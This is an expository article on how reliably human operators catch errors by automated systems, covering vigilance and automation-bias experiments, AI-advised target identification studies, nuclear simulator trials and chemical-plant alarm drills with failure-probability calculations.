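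During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. Despite extensive training, they missed more and more of the submarines' blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His participants watched a pointer step round a clock face for two hours and reported any double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later studies found that accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

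Observers often performed poorly from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 per cent to 75 per cent over two hours. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to just above 50. Fresh observers therefore missed at least 15 per cent of signals, whereas a chemical plant may assume that operators fail to respond to one alarm in ten. But the experimenters chose signals that were easy to overlook, so these miss rates do not apply to a loud alarm.

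An observer can report fewer signals for two reasons. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from the background, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports made when there was no signal. If H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and F is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake, the observer's sensitivity is:

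d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an observer starts by reporting 80 per cent of signals and 5 per cent of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Half an hour later, the observer reports only 60 per cent of signals. If false alarms have also fallen, to 1.3 per cent, d′ is still 2.5 and the observer has only become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 5 per cent, d′ has fallen to 1.9 and the observer has become worse at recognising signals.

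Researchers have never settled whether growing caution or declining sensitivity explains the vigilance decrement. In 1977, the psychologist John Swets concluded that growing caution almost always explained part of it and frequently all of it. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had declined in the vast majority. The 2025 review adds that the observer may have stopped looking for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations. An operator who has stopped looking needs a prompt. In a consent role, the machine provides one each time it requests approval, but in a veto role it may provide none, so the decrement is more dangerous there.

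Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, whereas urging participants to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. These interruptions took up about a tenth of the watch, and at a radar screen somebody else would have to cover that time.

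### Checking a machine too rarely

Complacency is a different problem because it depends on the operator's other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at a high or low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

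After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose system had varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but participants with other tasks had stopped looking often enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, also concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention.

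A participant who checks a dependable system less often may be using the time sensibly, since steering also needs attention. Some researchers therefore object to the word "complacency", which implies a fault in the person. The reason for checking less often doesn't affect the safety calculation, because the failure goes undetected either way.

Automation failures were also far more common in this experiment than they would be in a working cockpit. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Fewer participants noticed the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten. Because each participant supplies only one result, an experimenter using this design needs many participants to estimate with any precision how often people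 miss the failure.

### Missing what hardly ever appears

A very accurate machine rarely makes a wrong recommendation, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

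Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were hasty key presses. They repeated the experiment but let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a search of more realistic luggage images, and volunteers still missed many rare targets. An air defence operator who approves an engagement in haste may have no chance to correct it, so the original experiment, which did not allow corrections, is probably the better guide.

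The relevant measure for a consent role is how rare wrong labels are among the recommendations that reach the operator. If hostile tracks are so rare that most "hostile" labels are false, the operator has the opposite problem, because correct "hostile" labels are the less common ones.

### Learning to ignore alarms

Operators who hear many false alarms may begin to ignore the true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research showing that a person with an alarm system may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Such a low rate is hard to achieve when the hazard is rare.

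Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding main task while alarms of differing reliability went off. About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often they were true. If half of the alarms were true, they answered about half. The students could not tell which alarms were true, so they ignored many true ones.

If plant operators responded as the students did to an alarm that was false nine times in ten, they would answer only one real emergency in ten, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.9. Their actual PFD should be much lower, because they have more to lose than the students did and can usually check another instrument. But the experiment shows why a company that wants credit for an alarm response should look at how often the alarm is false as well as whether operators know what to do.

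### Following the machine against other evidence

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier divided the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. Errors of omission are the main danger when the machine acts unless a person vetoes it, and errors of commission are the main danger when the machine needs a person's consent to act.

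For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an automatic aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students using it missed the problem about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The comparison between the groups is fair because both had the same gauges, though professional crews might do much better than students with little practice.

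*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) tested whether a second person monitoring the system helped. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 41 per cent of events independently, both would miss about 17 per cent. The pairs showed no such improvement, so their failures were close to complete dependence as defined in THERP.

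Professional experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays, with suggested grades that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent. These figures overstate the medical danger, because a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, but they show how much a person's accuracy can depend on whether the machine is right.

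### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to air defence. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. They practised five times and then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

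Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the rate peaks in the middle because people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it. These figures count both good and bad changes, so they are not error rates. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice.

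*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. About half of the advice was right, so these rates understate how often wrong advice led people to switch to a wrong answer. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, gives rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

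The 8.3 per cent includes only cadets who switched to the wrong answer. It leaves out those who had already chosen it before the AI agreed with them, so it understates how often cadets would fail as a safeguard. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the main rounds were equally accurate, then after wrong advice about 31 per cent of cadets' final answers (23 wrong from the start plus 8 switched) and 66 per cent of civilians' (48 plus 18) would have been wrong. The real figures may be higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

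Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate the rate of spurious stops, because they probably include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the civilian total of 1,592 rounds is close to the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580). The cadet total is also close to the number expected on this basis.

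The cadets may have done better because of their training, as the paper suggests, but the experiment cannot show this. They differed from the civilians in many other ways, and took the test in 2025 rather than 2022. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, because participants could not change their answers in the rounds without advice.

### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task in which participants could not check the answer. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Each participant then saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which disagreed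 with the participant at random half of the time. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

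The robot's appearance mattered little. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and in the online experiment even a plain machine that replied by text box persuaded participants to reverse their answers 65.1 per cent of the time. Participants were more willing to change an answer from "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round, and more likely to reverse answers in which they had little confidence.

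Whether reversing was unreasonable depends on what participants could have known about the robot. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and an independent adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, the adviser is right in about 78 per cent of their disagreements, so following it would be sensible. This robot was no better than chance, but participants received no feedback that could have shown them this. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, yet in the online experiment they still rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues therefore show that people readily assume a machine is competent, but not how they would treat one whose record they knew.

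People may defer to human advisers as much as to machines. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then chose how deaths in an imaginary war should be divided between soldiers and civilians. After their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 48.8 per cent of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 47.6 per cent of those with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference between the two groups. The dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so none of these changes counts as an error. But if the result holds more widely, replacing the machine with a human adviser would not make an operator's judgement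 more independent.

### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument about skill loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. These include taking over when the automation fails, which is often when the process is hardest to control. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand loses the skill and lacks a current sense of what the process is doing. Better automation gives the operator less practice, so a highly reliable system may need more spending on training.

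In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how well people take over from a computer. Participants made navigation decisions with the computer's help until it failed. Those who had left more of the work to the computer understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. The experiment was too short to measure how skills fade over years. But it shows that people can be slow to take over even before their skills fade, which matters most when a crew has only a minute to act.

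Evidence on the slower loss has to come from working professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they carried out without AI afterwards. They may have lost some skill or alertness, but the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

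One possible remedy is adaptive automation, which shifts work between the machine and the person during operation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks, which may include making pilots less able to return to manual control. An air-defence crew would have to practise in exercises, since nobody would assign it real engagements just to maintain its skills.

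### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments decided first, and many still changed their minds after seeing the advice. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether deciding first helped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made such a comparison in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. As a group, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective ones least. Each measure also takes time, which an air-defence crew may not have.

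Varying the machine's reliability also keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Deliberately varying a weapon's reliability would be a poor way to use this effect. Suppose a classifier normally mislabels one friendly track in 10,000, and its designers let that rise to one in 1,000 half the time. The average error rate would be 5.5 times as high, so operators would have to cut the share of errors they miss by a factor of 5.5 just to keep the number of missed errors the same.

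Planting artificial errors avoids this drawback because it does not change the machine's real accuracy. Airport screeners already see artificial images of weapons for this reason. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers find rare targets afterwards. Several vigilance studies also found that people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. But a planted "hostile" label in a live air-defence system would need its own safeguard against a launch, and a crew that expected planted labels might hesitate to fire at a real missile.

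Frequent targets can also make people report more targets that are not there. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, both correct detections and false alarms rose when signals became more common. Any remedy that only makes an operator more suspicious also increases false alarms. The table applies signal detection theory to an air-defence operator with the same d′ of about 2.5 as the observer described earlier. Here the signal is a wrong "hostile" label, and a false alarm is a refusal to engage a real threat.

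| Wrong labels the operator catches | Real threats the operator refuses to engage |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 44% |

This operator could reach a PFD of 0.01 for wrong labels only by refusing almost half of all real threats. To catch more wrong labels without refusing more real threats, the operator needs better information, such as a separate list of returning aircraft.

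A display of the machine's uncertainty could provide some of that information. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate. But in this experiment the "thoroughly tested" adviser was wrong just as often, so the description only made cadets more likely to follow bad advice. A display that showed high confidence in a wrong label could similarly make an air-defence crew more likely to accept it.

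In Skitka and Mosier's experiment with pairs, teaching participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. On that evidence, such training would help more in a consent role than in a veto role, where the operator first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Why laboratory error rates are not PFDs

In these experiments, failure rates among people given wrong advice ranged from about 8 to 80 per cent. Much of this variation comes from the experimenters' choices, such as how hard the task was, how often the machine was wrong and whether participants could check its answer. An engineer could therefore cite one of these figures to support almost any claim about an operator's reliability.

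The frequency of machine errors is the hardest condition to make realistic in a laboratory. If a classifier mislabels one friendly track in 10,000, an operator would have to review about 290,000 friendly tracks to see 29 wrong labels, the fewest that could confirm that the operator's failure rate is below 0.1. At one track a minute, that would take about 600 eight-hour days. If the experimenter makes the machine wrong half of the time, the test takes only about an hour, but the participant soon learns to expect errors. The experiments on complacency and rare targets suggest that the same person would miss a larger share of errors in service, where errors are rare.

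Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Real operators have a much stronger reason to check carefully, but they may also be frightened, tired or under pressure to protect their own side. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful, despite its subject.

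Most experiments also tell participants exactly when to decide, so they don't test whether an operator would notice the problem. The drills with printed alarm cards at chemical plants had the same limitation. But many experiments withhold help that a real operator might have, such as a colleague at another radar or a telephone line to headquarters.

An average rate can also hide large differences between people. A rate of 8 per cent could mean that every cadet follows wrong advice about one time in 12, or that one cadet in 12 always follows it and the others never do. A selection test could remove most of the risk in the second case but would remove none in the first.

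Comparisons between experimental conditions are more likely to carry over to real work than the error rates themselves. In Wolfe's experiment, making targets rare increased the miss rate about fourfold. A reliability analyst could use that as a provisional multiplier, much as Williams drew on published experiments for HEART, but would still need a base rate from trained operators doing the actual job.

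## Simulator trials with trained crews

Nuclear plant operators train in full-scale simulators, which are replicas of their control room where a computer model of the reactor responds to their actions. The crews are licensed, follow their real emergency procedures and work in their usual roles, so their error rates should be a better guide to real work than those of students in a laboratory. But crews expect something to go wrong in a simulator, whereas at the plant they may go years without an emergency. Simulator results may therefore understate how often crews miss the first signs of trouble.

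### Fourteen crews at Halden

The largest test of human reliability methods against real crews used a research simulator in Halden, Norway. According to the NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 licensed crews each dealt with four simulated accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know what the accidents would be, the analysts did not see the crews' results, and the staff who scored the crews did not see the predictions.

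The accidents involved the steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. In two accidents a tube broke, and in the other two the generators lost their water supply. One accident of each kind resembled routine training, while the other included extra faults that hid what was happening. The table shows some results from *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016).

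| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | Close to routine training | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | Steam pipe also broken, radiation readings lost | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Display correctly shows the valve open | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Display wrongly shows the valve closed | 7 of 7 |
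| Start emergency cooling before the generators boil dry | Water-level gauges working | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators boil dry | Two of three level gauges wrong, one pump degraded | 7 of 10 |

The NRC's report lists no failures for the first task, but the difference of one crew hardly matters. Simulator problems left only ten usable crews for the loss of water supply.

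The relief valve case is the closest parallel to a wrong "hostile" label. All the crews had the same leak, but half saw a correct display and half a wrong one. All seven crews with the wrong display failed, while none with the correct display did. SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.50 for a misleading display when everything else is normal. If that were the true rate, seven failures in a row would happen less than one time in 100. But these crews also had a broken tube and a short deadline, so the display may not explain the whole failure rate.

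In the last task, the procedure required crews to start emergency cooling when the water level fell below 12 per cent in two of the three generators. Two gauges had stuck just above 12 per cent while the generators emptied, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never have started it. Some crews were so absorbed in restoring the water supply that they did not question the levels on their screens. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a similar problem with the missing IFF reply.

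The failure rates at Halden are higher than a plant should expect in an ordinary emergency. The researchers made some accidents unusually difficult and set stricter deadlines than a normal risk analysis would. Several crews that missed a deadline later completed the task and controlled the accident.

### What the analysts predicted

Analysts disagreed widely about the same task, even though they had detailed descriptions of the accidents. Liao and colleagues left out the highest and lowest estimates of error probability and found that the rest typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the broken-tube tasks. The factor was about ten for the loss of water supply, but the analysts made those predictions later, after discussing the first results, so practice may account for some of the closer agreement.

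Most teams correctly gave the hardest tasks the highest error probabilities, but many of these were too low. Some analysts had ignored the difficulty of diagnosis, while others had described the difficulties well but had not raised their probabilities to match. A few analyses gave similar probabilities to tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator cannot assume that a particular method will always give a cautious estimate.

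Analysts were too pessimistic about what would happen after a first failure. Seven crews failed to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry, and all seven started it within the next 25 minutes. Many analysts had used THERP's dependence formulas. Under high dependence, the second failure has a probability of at least 0.5, so seven successes would happen at most one time in 128. Moderate dependence could still be right, since its minimum probability of 0.14 would produce seven successes about one time in three. The crews probably recovered because the plant's worsening condition gave them new information. An air-defence crew that has already launched a missile has much less time to use new information.

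The crews also differed more than the methods allow for. They moved through the same procedures at different speeds and sometimes by different routes, and they divided the work differently. Most methods estimate the error probability of a typical crew and do not account for how a crew's early choice can change the rest of the accident.

### Different teams using the same method

At Halden, only one method had more than one team using it, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the disagreement. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by assigning two or three teams to each of four methods, nine teams in all. The teams visited an American plant, interviewed its trainers and watched a crew in the simulator before making their predictions. Four of the plant's crews then faced three simulated accidents.

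All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to protect the seals of the main reactor pumps after the seals lost cooling. The many alarms set off by a failed electrical panel distracted the crews from the loss of cooling. Three of the four failed to deal in time with a broken tube that could be hidden by the flow of water into the generator. All three crews that attempted the easiest task, dealing with an ordinary broken tube, succeeded.

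The analysts all recognised that this last task was the easiest, but their error probabilities for it differed by a factor of about 1,000, compared with 10 to 30 for the other tasks. One reason for the spread was that two of the three teams using a method from the US Electric Power Research Institute left out the chance that the crew would correct its own mistake. The third team included it and got a much lower figure. Both SPAR-H teams used the same eight factors, but their results were less consistent than those from some other methods. With only two or three teams per method, the study could not reliably show which was most consistent.

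Teams could also reach similar totals through different reasoning. One team might attribute most of the risk to a wrong diagnosis, and another to a mistake in operating the controls. Forester and colleagues see this as a serious problem because the two errors require different improvements.

### Why small trials leave wide uncertainty

Fourteen crews is a large sample for a simulator study but still a small one for estimating the probability of a rare event. If no crew fails, the 90 per cent uncertainty range for the error probability runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.1, according to Liao and colleagues. A probability at the bottom of that range would meet the requirement for SIL 3, while one at the top would barely justify the tenfold credit for answering an alarm. If 7 of 14 crews fail, the range is proportionally much narrower, at about 0.3 to 0.7. Simulators therefore give the most precise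 results for tasks that crews often fail, and designers should not leave those tasks to an operator.

Using the average of the range does not solve the problem, because the average depends heavily on what the researchers assumed before the trial. Even when nobody failed, it could be between 0.01 and 0.1. Liao and colleagues therefore advise against using these averages in a plant's risk analysis.

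The researchers looked at how crews struggled as well as whether they failed. They ranked tasks by difficulty using interviews, recordings and how closely crews met the deadlines. This method could rank one task above another even if no crew had failed either, but it relied partly on the researchers' judgement, so a prediction that matches the ranking is less convincing than one that matches a measured failure rate.

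### Databases built from routine training

Researchers can get far more data from the training that operators already do. In 2011, the NRC and a US plant agreed to develop SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), a system in which the plant's instructors record how crews perform. In *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, Chang and Franklin (2018) explain that an earlier NRC database had collected detailed accounts of about 20 real events. Those accounts helped explain errors, but researchers could not calculate error rates from them because the database had no matching record of successes.

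A SACADA record covers one training objective, such as noticing that a cooling pump has failed. Before the crews begin, instructors describe the conditions, including the workload and the time available. Afterwards, they record whether each crew performed satisfactorily. By 2018, the database held about 25,000 results. The Korean system HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction) divides the work into smaller steps, such as comparing two readings, and researchers extract the results from videos and simulator logs. It has about 45,000 rows of data from one type of reactor simulator.

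In *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) used both databases to estimate the probability that a crew would fail to start feed and bleed. In this emergency cooling procedure, which some Halden crews had started too late, the crew pumps cold water into the reactor and lets hot water and steam out. Three analyses of SACADA data gave error probabilities of 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061, and the HuREX estimate was 0.039. All four are lower than the 0.1 that may normally be assumed for an operator at a chemical plant.

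The totals agree more closely than the figures behind them. For the decision to begin feed and bleed, one SACADA analysis gave a probability of 0.0034 and another gave 0.053, about 16 times as high. The first analysis pooled results from similar conditions, while the second used only exact matches. Exact matches are scarce because SACADA can describe 60,000 to 3 million combinations of conditions for each kind of mental task, and most will have few or no results.

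Even the pooled analysis relied on only seven failures. The estimate for noticing that the plant needed cooling was based on two failures in 155 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.6 per cent. The HuREX estimate also relied partly on judgement. The error rates for individual steps added up to 0.078, and the analysts halved this, assuming that a later check in the procedure would catch half of the errors.

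At Halden, seven of ten crews started the same emergency cooling too late when the gauges were wrong. The reactors and deadlines were different, so the gap from the databases' 2 to 6 per cent cannot be attributed to faulty gauges alone. But using the database figure for every accident could badly underestimate the risk when a plant's instruments are misleading.

Licensed operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1 per cent, in formal simulator examinations covered by an NRC study. The study drew no conclusion about real accidents because it did not assess how well the examinations reflected performance in them. Chang and Franklin say that analysts must adjust SACADA figures for the differences between training and a real event, including stress, the makeup of the crew and what counts as success.

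*Symptom Identification, Modeling, and Context Observation Data Mining System* (Petkov, 2026) describes a planned system to extract error data automatically from simulator training at Bulgaria's Kozloduy nuclear plant. The plant needs it because serious accidents are too rare to provide enough data on how operators respond to them. Automatic recording would make results easier to collect, but trainers would still have to include rare and misleading situations in the exercises.

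### Simulators for weapon crews

Researchers have often used weapon simulations to study how much work one operator can handle. For an influential 2007 paper, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results also suggested that performance drops sharply once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

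A navy could use this result to limit how many missiles it assigns to one person. But a general decline in performance does not show how often an operator would approve a strike on the wrong target, or whether a consent or a veto role would be safer at the same workload. Requiring consent for every missile adds work, while an operator with only a veto may be too busy to notice an error before the missile strikes.

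For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators about the skills Patriot crews need and the problems they face. Participants ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average score, 6.9. Difficulty identifying tracks scored 3.8, and automation bias scored 3.0.

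The low scores are surprising because a misidentified track and trust in the system both contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Participants may have considered these problems less harmful than the others, or people may find it hard to recognise automation bias in themselves. Technical specialists among the trainers and evaluators seemed more concerned about automation bias than other participants, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The operators averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience and the trainers 13.

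These rankings cannot give a human error probability, because a problem can be very harmful but rare. The researchers also examined past evaluation data from the Patriot training programme, but the paper does not report the results. Such data might give an error rate if they showed how crews handled friendly tracks that the computer had mislabelled.

The records are useful only if the exercises include such tracks. Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a 2004 student presentation at MIT, stated that Patriot console simulators did not train crews to deal with false targets. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the British inquiry's finding that training had concentrated on recognising threats. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for Patriot simulations with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The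 board's full report is classified, but Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006) quotes this recommendation and argues that air-defence training relied too heavily on routine drills and needed clearer performance standards and better feedback.

A crew that has seen the computer mislabel a friendly aircraft will probably be more suspicious of the next label, so each crew may provide only one result that represents normal service. Even the largest air forces and armies have a limited number of crews to test.

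A trial could still show which equipment or procedures help. Suppose two-thirds of crews would engage a mislabelled friendly aircraft if they saw only the computer's label, but 30 per cent would if they also had a separate list of returning flights. A trial with about 25 crews in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Confirming a failure rate below one in 100 would take 299 surprise tests without a failure. Both trials would also need to include tracks of real threats, so that the researchers could count wrongful refusals to engage.

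## Records and drills of operators at work

Operators at a working plant answer alarms on every shift. Supervisors can also drill them at their own posts, applying the idea of a proof test to a person. A plant can therefore collect more trials than a simulator study with a dozen crews.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an operator fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

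(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The last column of the table assumes that 20 operators each do one drill a year on the same alarm.

| PFD to demonstrate | Trials needed without a failure | Time for a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.5 years |
| 0.01 | 300 | 15 years |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 150 years |

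A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the plant would need about 47 trials instead of 30 to support a PFD of 0.1. It could realistically collect that many, but it could hardly demonstrate a PFD of 0.001 for a person, because the staff, the equipment and the alarm would all change long before the drills were complete.

### Alarm drills at three chemical plants

In 2011, Bridges published results from drills with printed alarm cards at a batch plant in Texas, a specialty chemical plant in Alberta and an ammonia and urea plant in Malaysia. Supervisors and engineers picked operators at random. Most drills came with little warning, and they covered all shifts. The operator had to walk to the equipment and show the correct action before time ran out.

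The upper limits in this table come from the exact version of the formula.

| Plant | Alarms | Drills | Average response per alarm | Time allowed | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 18 | 2.2 to 2.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 | 0.15 |
| Alberta | 4 | 20 | 4.9 to 6.3 minutes | 15 or 30 minutes | 0 | 0.14 |
| Malaysia | 6 | 60 | 4.9 to 7.0 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 | 0.05 |
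| All three | 12 | 98 | | | 0 | 0.03 |

Bridges accepts a PFD of 0.1 for all 12 alarms. Taken alone, the drill records support that figure with 95 per cent confidence only for the Malaysian alarms, and only if all six count as one task. Each alarm in Alberta had five drills, and five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

Real emergencies are more stressful than drills, so Bridges advises doubling the error rate observed in drills. Doubling a rate of zero has no effect, so doubling the upper limit makes more sense. The Malaysian upper limit then becomes 0.097, which only just qualifies, and the Texan one becomes 0.31.

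The 2026 paper by Bridges and colleagues reprints these results without adding new drills. It also estimates that, even with excellent working conditions, operators will fail to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less often. At a failure rate of one in ten, the chance of 98 successes in a row would have been about one in 30,000. Either the estimate is too pessimistic or the drills were much easier than real events. The second explanation is plausible because the card alerted operators to the alarm, so they didn't have to notice it themselves.

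All three authors of the 2026 paper work for a consulting firm that advises plants on these methods, so they have a commercial interest in companies using them. The firm also holds the copyright on a formula for companies that would rather calculate the PFD than run drills. It starts from a lowest possible error rate of 0.0008 and adjusts it for practice and working conditions:

PFD = 0.0008 × practice factor × multipliers for working conditions

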